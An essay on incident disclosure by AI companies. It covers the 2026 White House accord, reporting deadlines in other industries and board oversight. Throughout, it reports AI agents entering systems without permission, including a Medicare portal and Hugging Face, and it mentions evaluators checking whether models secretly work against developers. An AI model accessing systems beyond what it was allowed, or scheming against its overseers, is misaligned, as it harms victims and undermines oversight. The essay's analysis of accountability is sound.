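On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the text. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to ensure that the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team would check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator would assess them. Each company would also designate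 an independent board committee to receive reports from both and make sure that the problems they found were fixed.

The accord is more specific about the role of directors than any of the three state laws. If the committee receives the auditor's reports directly, managers cannot cut the account of an incident to a brief mention before the directors see it. But none of the accord's four commitments commits a company to telling victims, regulators or the public about an incident. The accord doesn't specify what events trigger a report or set a deadline for one, so a company could follow it fully and never disclose an incident to any of them.

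The accord is also voluntary. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal means of enforcement and that Trump called it "morally binding". The companies accepted in the text that it might later make sense to turn the commitments into law. The government has not appointed a common auditor or prescribed a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose an auditor and agree with it on what to examine.

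A public promise can still acquire some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and it might also pursue a company that advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring it. Bonta makes a similar argument when he says OpenAI's earlier assurances about its testing were deceptive. The risk for the public is that companies will respond with vaguer promises.

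On 3 December officials met the signatories to set deadlines. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, each company is to form its internal team and hire its outside auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its controls in place and "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

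Under this timetable, a company without a suitable committee could hire its auditor a month before the directors meant to supervise the auditor first meet, so management would choose who checks its work. By contrast, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes the board's audit committee responsible for hiring the accounting firm at American listed companies. OpenAI could avoid the problem by asking its existing Safety and Security Committee to choose the auditor. Reuters did not name any new board committee that the companies had formed under the accord.

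ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, in the week of Bonta's lawsuit, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and said their work supported its commitments under the accord. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a broader task than the single week of events it reviewed after the Hugging Face incident. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish its findings.

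Transluce is the most interesting choice because it had already found signs of unannounced activity by OpenAI's agents. Its new task is to look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of how models behave after training. This is useful, but none of the four assignments, as ITPro describes them, is to search OpenAI's records for undisclosed incidents.

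## What the working arrangements share, and the case against separation

The companies that signed the White House accord must now decide which incidents to report to their auditors and board committees, and how soon. Other industries have dealt with similar questions for longer. The table compares their arrangements with those for AI companies, and its last column shows who can ask why a report was late.

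| Arrangement | What triggers a report | Who decides | When the clock starts | Who receives it | Who may edit it | How staff can bypass managers | Who reviews late reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American carmakers | A safety defect | The company | When the company decides it has a defect (five working days) | NHTSA | The company, including its lawyers | GM added an internal programme for safety concerns | NHTSA, which can seek fines |
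| American nuclear operators | An event on a list | Usually the control-room manager | Usually when the event happens (one to eight hours) | NRC | The company, which must also send updates | Call the NRC or talk to its resident inspector | NRC |
| Medicines on sale in the EU | A suspected serious side effect, whatever the cause | Safety staff under the qualified person | When anyone working for the company has four basic facts (15 days) | Medicines regulators | The company, with the qualified person answerable for completeness | The qualified person can contact EMA directly | Regulators' inspectors |
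| AstraZeneca's American vaccine trial | The monitors' own concern about the data | Outside doctors and statisticians | No fixed clock | The company and US government agencies | The monitors | The monitors did not work for the company | No deadline to miss |
| American listed companies, cyber incidents | A material incident on the company's own systems | Senior managers, often with a disclosure committee | When the company decides the incident is material (four business days) | Investors and the public | Managers and lawyers | Report to the SEC | SEC |
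| Boeing since its settlement with shareholders | A significant safety incident or regulatory action | Managers | When Boeing learns of it (a goal of 24 hours) | Directors | Managers | Ombudsperson or Speak Up | Directors |
| OpenAI's procedure of September 2026 | An employee flags misbehaviour | Technical staff | After the flag (six or twelve business days, or no deadline) | The public, with private warnings to third parties | Technical staff, with no published rule on later changes | Appeal to senior leadership, or report to a regulator | Nobody outside OpenAI |
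| State AI laws | Injury, catastrophe, or deception of the developer that raises catastrophic risk | The company | On discovery in California (15 days). New York and Illinois allow 72 hours | State agencies | The company | In California, anonymous concerns reach directors every quarter | State officials |
| European code of practice | Serious harm, disruption or a serious cybersecurity breach | The company | When the company becomes aware (two to fifteen days) | AI Office and national authorities | The company | Internal channels for concerns | European Commission |

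### Reporting before the explanation

Reports tend to arrive sooner when the person making them doesn't first have to decide what the event means. A nuclear operator reports an unplanned shutdown within hours, and a drug company reports a patient's heart attack even though it may have nothing to do with the drug. GM's staff first had to agree that the company had a safety defect, which took years. OpenAI published nothing about the German wiki because it had classified the episode as research.

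It also helps if an outsider expects the report and can check it, as inspectors of nuclear plants and drug companies can. The Australian government was not expecting OpenAI's email about Medicare.

Someone close to the facts must be able to go around a manager who wants to wait without losing their job. AI companies have done least about this. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any company secrets, and OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on sensitive information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to the company's safety bodies, Korbak,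 Wang and Balesni complained that employees were now "left guessing where the line is". Whoever is right about the dismissals, an engineer is unlikely to go around her managers if she can't tell whether she could be fired for it. OpenAI could reduce the doubt by listing the outside organisations that staff may talk to and what they may tell them.

Most of these cases became famous because something went wrong. A drug company that reports a death on time doesn't make the news, nor does a carmaker that successfully hides a defect. The cases can therefore show how a particular report came to be late, but not how often any arrangement prevents delay.

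Several of these cases also fit the pattern poorly. TEPCO's staff avoided the term "core melt" even though it was on their list of reportable events. The hole in Davis-Besse's reactor lid grew for years even though the plant had resident inspectors. The Medicare delay is hard to blame on publicists, since OpenAI's security team seems to have caused it without them.

Concern about publicity can also speed up disclosure. According to Information Age, a political staffer in the responsible minister's office asked on 19 September whether Services Australia had told the country's AI Safety Institute about the breach, and suggested doing so early the next week, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The staffer thought of the institute before the agency's security staff did. The agency's head of information security replied that his team had concentrated on verifying the flaw, limiting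 the damage and looking for anything else the agent had done.

### The Medicare breach under seven clocks

OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by Wednesday 12 August 2026, and its email reached Services Australia on 10 September, Australian time. The next table lists seven deadlines, counted from 12 August.

| Deadline | Expiry date | Days before the email | Where the deadline comes from | Would it have applied? |
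|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | Saturday 15 August | 26 | New York and Illinois AI laws | No. They take effect in 2027 and cover graver events |
| Five calendar days | Monday 17 August | 24 | European code, for serious cybersecurity breaches | Possibly, but the report would have gone to European authorities |
| Four business days | Tuesday 18 August | 23 | SEC rule on cyber incidents | No. OpenAI is not listed, and the agent entered someone else's system |
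| Five business days | Wednesday 19 August | 22 | American law on car defects | No |
| Six business days | Thursday 20 August | 21 | OpenAI's target for publishing simple cases | No. OpenAI set the target in September, and it excludes complex third-party cases |
| 15 days | Thursday 27 August | 14 | California's SB 53, and EU law on serious side effects | Probably not under SB 53, since nobody was hurt. The EU law covers only medicines |
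| Twelve business days | Friday 28 August | 13 | OpenAI's target for cases that need a minor investigation | No, for the same reasons as the six-day target |

None of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia. The dates only show how long lawmakers, regulators and OpenAI itself have thought reasonable for reporting other kinds of bad news. But even the longest of the seven deadlines would have passed almost two weeks before the email.

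The count could be slightly off. The security team had documented the breach "by" 12 August, so it may have found the breach earlier, and every deadline would then fall earlier too. The email went out on the morning of 9 September, California time, so each gap would be a day shorter if 12 August is also a Californian date.

When the clock starts matters far more than how long it runs. If it had started only when OpenAI felt sure of its facts, perhaps on 9 September, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 12 September, and OpenAI would have met all seven deadlines after four weeks of silence. If it had started at the break-in, as most of the nuclear clocks do, even a 15-day deadline would have expired on 4 July, before OpenAI knew about the break-in. Starting at discovery is fairer to the company but also rewards it for not looking, so the rule needs to include a duty to search the logs.

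Australia may soon set its own deadline for reporting AI safety incidents. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the breach, without publishing the review's findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes Recommendation 3, under which the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". News outlets have nevertheless described the result as compulsory reporting. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, for example, reports that companies will have to report misaligned behaviour immediately. The recommendation does cover "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents, so a law that followed it closely could apply to another incident like the one involving the German wiki.

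Australia has not said how quickly companies would have to notify the government, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that national AI standards due by the end of 2026 would prescribe a proper way of notifying the government. Such a rule would at least prevent the next warning from being sent to a mailbox for public tips.

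### Boards and the speed of recalls

Too few AI incidents are known to test statistically whether a different board would have disclosed them sooner. But researchers have studied boards in other industries, and one group measured nearly the same delay, the number of days between a company learning of a defect and starting a recall.

*The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak, Post and colleagues, 2021) examined 4,271 medical product recalls between 2002 and 2013, from all 92 listed companies that made such products in those years. The share of women on their boards ranged from none to 45 per cent. For the most dangerous defects, companies with at least one female director started recalls 28 days sooner, or 35 per cent faster, than companies with none, according to Citeline's *Want To Make Faster Class I Recall Decisions?*. A 10 per cent increase in the share of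 women was associated with starting recalls 16 days sooner, or 20 per cent faster. Both pairs of figures imply that companies otherwise took about 80 days to start a recall of this kind. OpenAI's 29 days look quick by comparison, but OpenAI only had to send an email, not retrieve products from hospitals and patients.

Lehigh University's *A lifesaving reason to have more women on boards* explains that boards with one woman were no faster than all-male boards. The improvement began with two women and grew with three, so the 28-day average presumably combines boards that were no faster with boards that were much faster. Wowak and colleagues also found that companies with more female directors recalled more products for minor defects, which a company can easily ignore.

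Women were not assigned to these boards at random. A company that appoints several women may also have better managers or more careful lawyers, and either could speed up a recall. The researchers also did not set out to measure whether directors were independent or whether the board had a safety committee.

A related study of workplace safety suggests how a board might have this effect without deciding on individual cases. One of its researchers, quoted by the Mendoza School of Business, expects a board with more women to "specifically ask the top management team to report to them on workplace safety". The team got the same result for directors from ethnic minorities. If asking for these reports makes the difference, any board could do it, whatever its composition.

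The best evidence on independence comes from a rule change in the early 2000s, when American stock exchanges began to require listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Researchers compared companies that had to appoint new directors with those that already had an independent majority, before and after the change. They used almost 35,000 observations, each covering one workplace in one year, according to Safety+Health's *Independence on corporate boards benefits worker safety, researchers say*. The rate of work-related injury and illness fell by about 9 to 10 per cent more in the companies that had to change than in the others.

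This design is stronger than the recall study's because the companies did not choose when to change. *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) reports that these companies spent more on safety and more often tied the chief executive's pay to it. But fewer injuries do not imply faster disclosure. A bonus for few incidents can also encourage managers to underreport them, so an AI company that copied the idea should reward prompt reporting instead. The article adds that shareholders elect the directors, and that not all shareholders want to spend money on other people's safety.

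Committees have a weaker record. Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin (2015), in *The changing nature of corporate board activity*, found that committees' share of board activity rose from 36 per cent before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to 47 per cent afterwards. Directors therefore did more of their work without executives in the room, but the change did not appear to add value. The paper was very preliminary, and a safety committee might be worth having even if it does nothing for shareholders. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that creating a committee will improve matters.

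Research on toys bears more directly on who should make the decision. strategy+business describes a study that found toy companies initiated more than half of all toy recalls but took much longer over them than retailers or even distributors. Toy companies may be slower because announcing a design defect means blaming themselves, while a retailer can blame its supplier. Retailers are also closer to customers and may hear of problems first. Both explanations are a concern for AI companies, which usually have no retailer between them and the people their agents affect.

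### False alarms

A manager who wants to keep disclosure decisions away from an independent safety officer has a serious case, starting with the unreliability of early information. OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face was wrong about both the model and its motive. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told The Straits Times that the company's search of old records relies on AI to flag suspicious activity for humans to examine. If one flag in ten were genuine and OpenAI passed on every flag, it would send nine false alarms for each real break-in, and the security staff receiving them would soon stop reading them. A public false alarm could be worse, because a company that announced a possible theft of medical records and withdrew the claim a week later would have frightened thousands of patients needlessly.

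These are good reasons not to report raw flags, but they don't justify waiting until the company understands everything. The reporting deadline could run from when a person has looked at the logs and confirmed that an agent entered a computer without permission, even if that person doesn't yet know why the agent did it or whether it read anything important. In the first notice, the company can state what it has confirmed, what it is still checking and when it will write again, which is roughly how American nuclear operators already report.

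Lawmakers can also reduce the penalties for honest mistakes. HeadTopics reports that companies which report in time are expected to receive some protection from penalties under Australia's plans. A few false alarms would still get through, but a security team that searches its logs for an afternoon and finds nothing loses much less than one whose server stays open for a month. Lehane concedes that OpenAI should have been "a lot faster".

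### Open flaws and reluctant victims

Publication can hurt the people it is meant to help. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a flaw after somebody detected it, and that AI had cut this to about 10 hours. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice OpenAI's email. If OpenAI had published the details when it sent the email, an attacker could have used the flaw before the agency read the warning.

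Some victims will also want silence for reasons unrelated to a flaw. A small charity might lose donors if they learned that an AI company's agent had accessed its files without permission. Publishing the charity's name would harm it again, though it did nothing to invite the intrusion.

This argument concerns only publication, so it gives no reason to withhold a warning from the victim. Burke's 10-hour figure makes a private warning more urgent, because OpenAI's 29 days are about 70 times as long. The safety officer could therefore warn the victim at once and delay the public account until the victim has fixed the vulnerability.

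Someone has to make sure that delay ends, and neither the company nor the victim is a good choice, since disclosure may embarrass both. American securities law lets the Attorney General postpone a cyber notice for limited periods. Where an AI company has no regulator to ask, its board safety committee could set the disclosure date and be required to approve any extension in writing. The victim could keep its name out of the report, as OpenAI now allows for older cases, but could not block the report. Leaving out the name won't always protect the victim, because in most countries a description of a national health insurer's statistics portal identifies the insurer. The committee would then have to weigh embarrassment against the public's interest in knowing, and a government agency deserves less protection from embarrassment than a charity.

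### Directors with other jobs

Requiring part-time directors to approve each disclosure would probably slow it down. Most know less about the incident than the engineer who found it, and they would depend on management's briefing. They would also share the blame for any error in a notice they approved, which would give them a reason to ask for another week of investigation.

This objection holds for approvals, and a board would do better not to give them. A safety officer could send the first notice to a victim or regulator without asking anybody, and copy it to the directors. The directors need the copy because an officer can also have a record to protect, as Uber's security chief did. They would then have a smaller job that suits people who meet a few times a year. They could set the deadlines, read a list of every late notice with the reason for it, settle disputes between the officer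 and the chief executive, and decide whether anyone may dismiss the officer.

Independent directors would still depend on management for much of what they knew. But a list of late notices is easier to check than a general assurance about safety, particularly if an outside auditor can compare it with the logs. Independent directors seem to have reduced workplace injuries by changing budgets and pay, without needing to hear about each accident as it happened.

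### Help with wording, without a veto

In an emergency, people need one clear account of what has happened and what to do. If a company and its safety officer contradict each other, people may believe neither, and the doubt can do more harm than the error, as it may have done with AstraZeneca's vaccine. A government managing an evacuation, as Japan's was in 2011, also needs to hear from the company before the public does.

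Communications staff are also good at making important news hard to miss, which engineers often do badly. A competent publicist might have moved the break-in to the first line of OpenAI's email to Services Australia and had someone phone the agency.

All of this supports letting communications staff help with the wording, but it doesn't justify giving them a veto over whether or when the notice goes out, or which facts it contains. In the invented university case, an editor could fairly object to "a stolen password", because a student had left the password in public, and changing the phrase would make the notice more accurate. If the same editor reduced the break-in to an interaction with "an external system", that would amount to a veto over the most important fact. The company can still publish a single text, as long as the person who investigated the incident reads the final version and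 can put facts back.

Apollo Research, one of the evaluators now working inside OpenAI, has negotiated terms of this kind, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable", and Apollo can tell readers how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

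The terms leave OpenAI with some control, and they cover a team of six for four months. thezvi also argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. Still, the terms would work well as an editing rule for a company's own safety officer. The press office could ask for any change, and the officer could refuse those that hid what had happened.

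A chief executive and a safety officer will sometimes still disagree about the facts, and it is better for them to do so in front of the directors before a statement goes out than in the newspapers afterwards. If that fails, a correction can still be worth some public confusion, as it was with AstraZeneca's figures.
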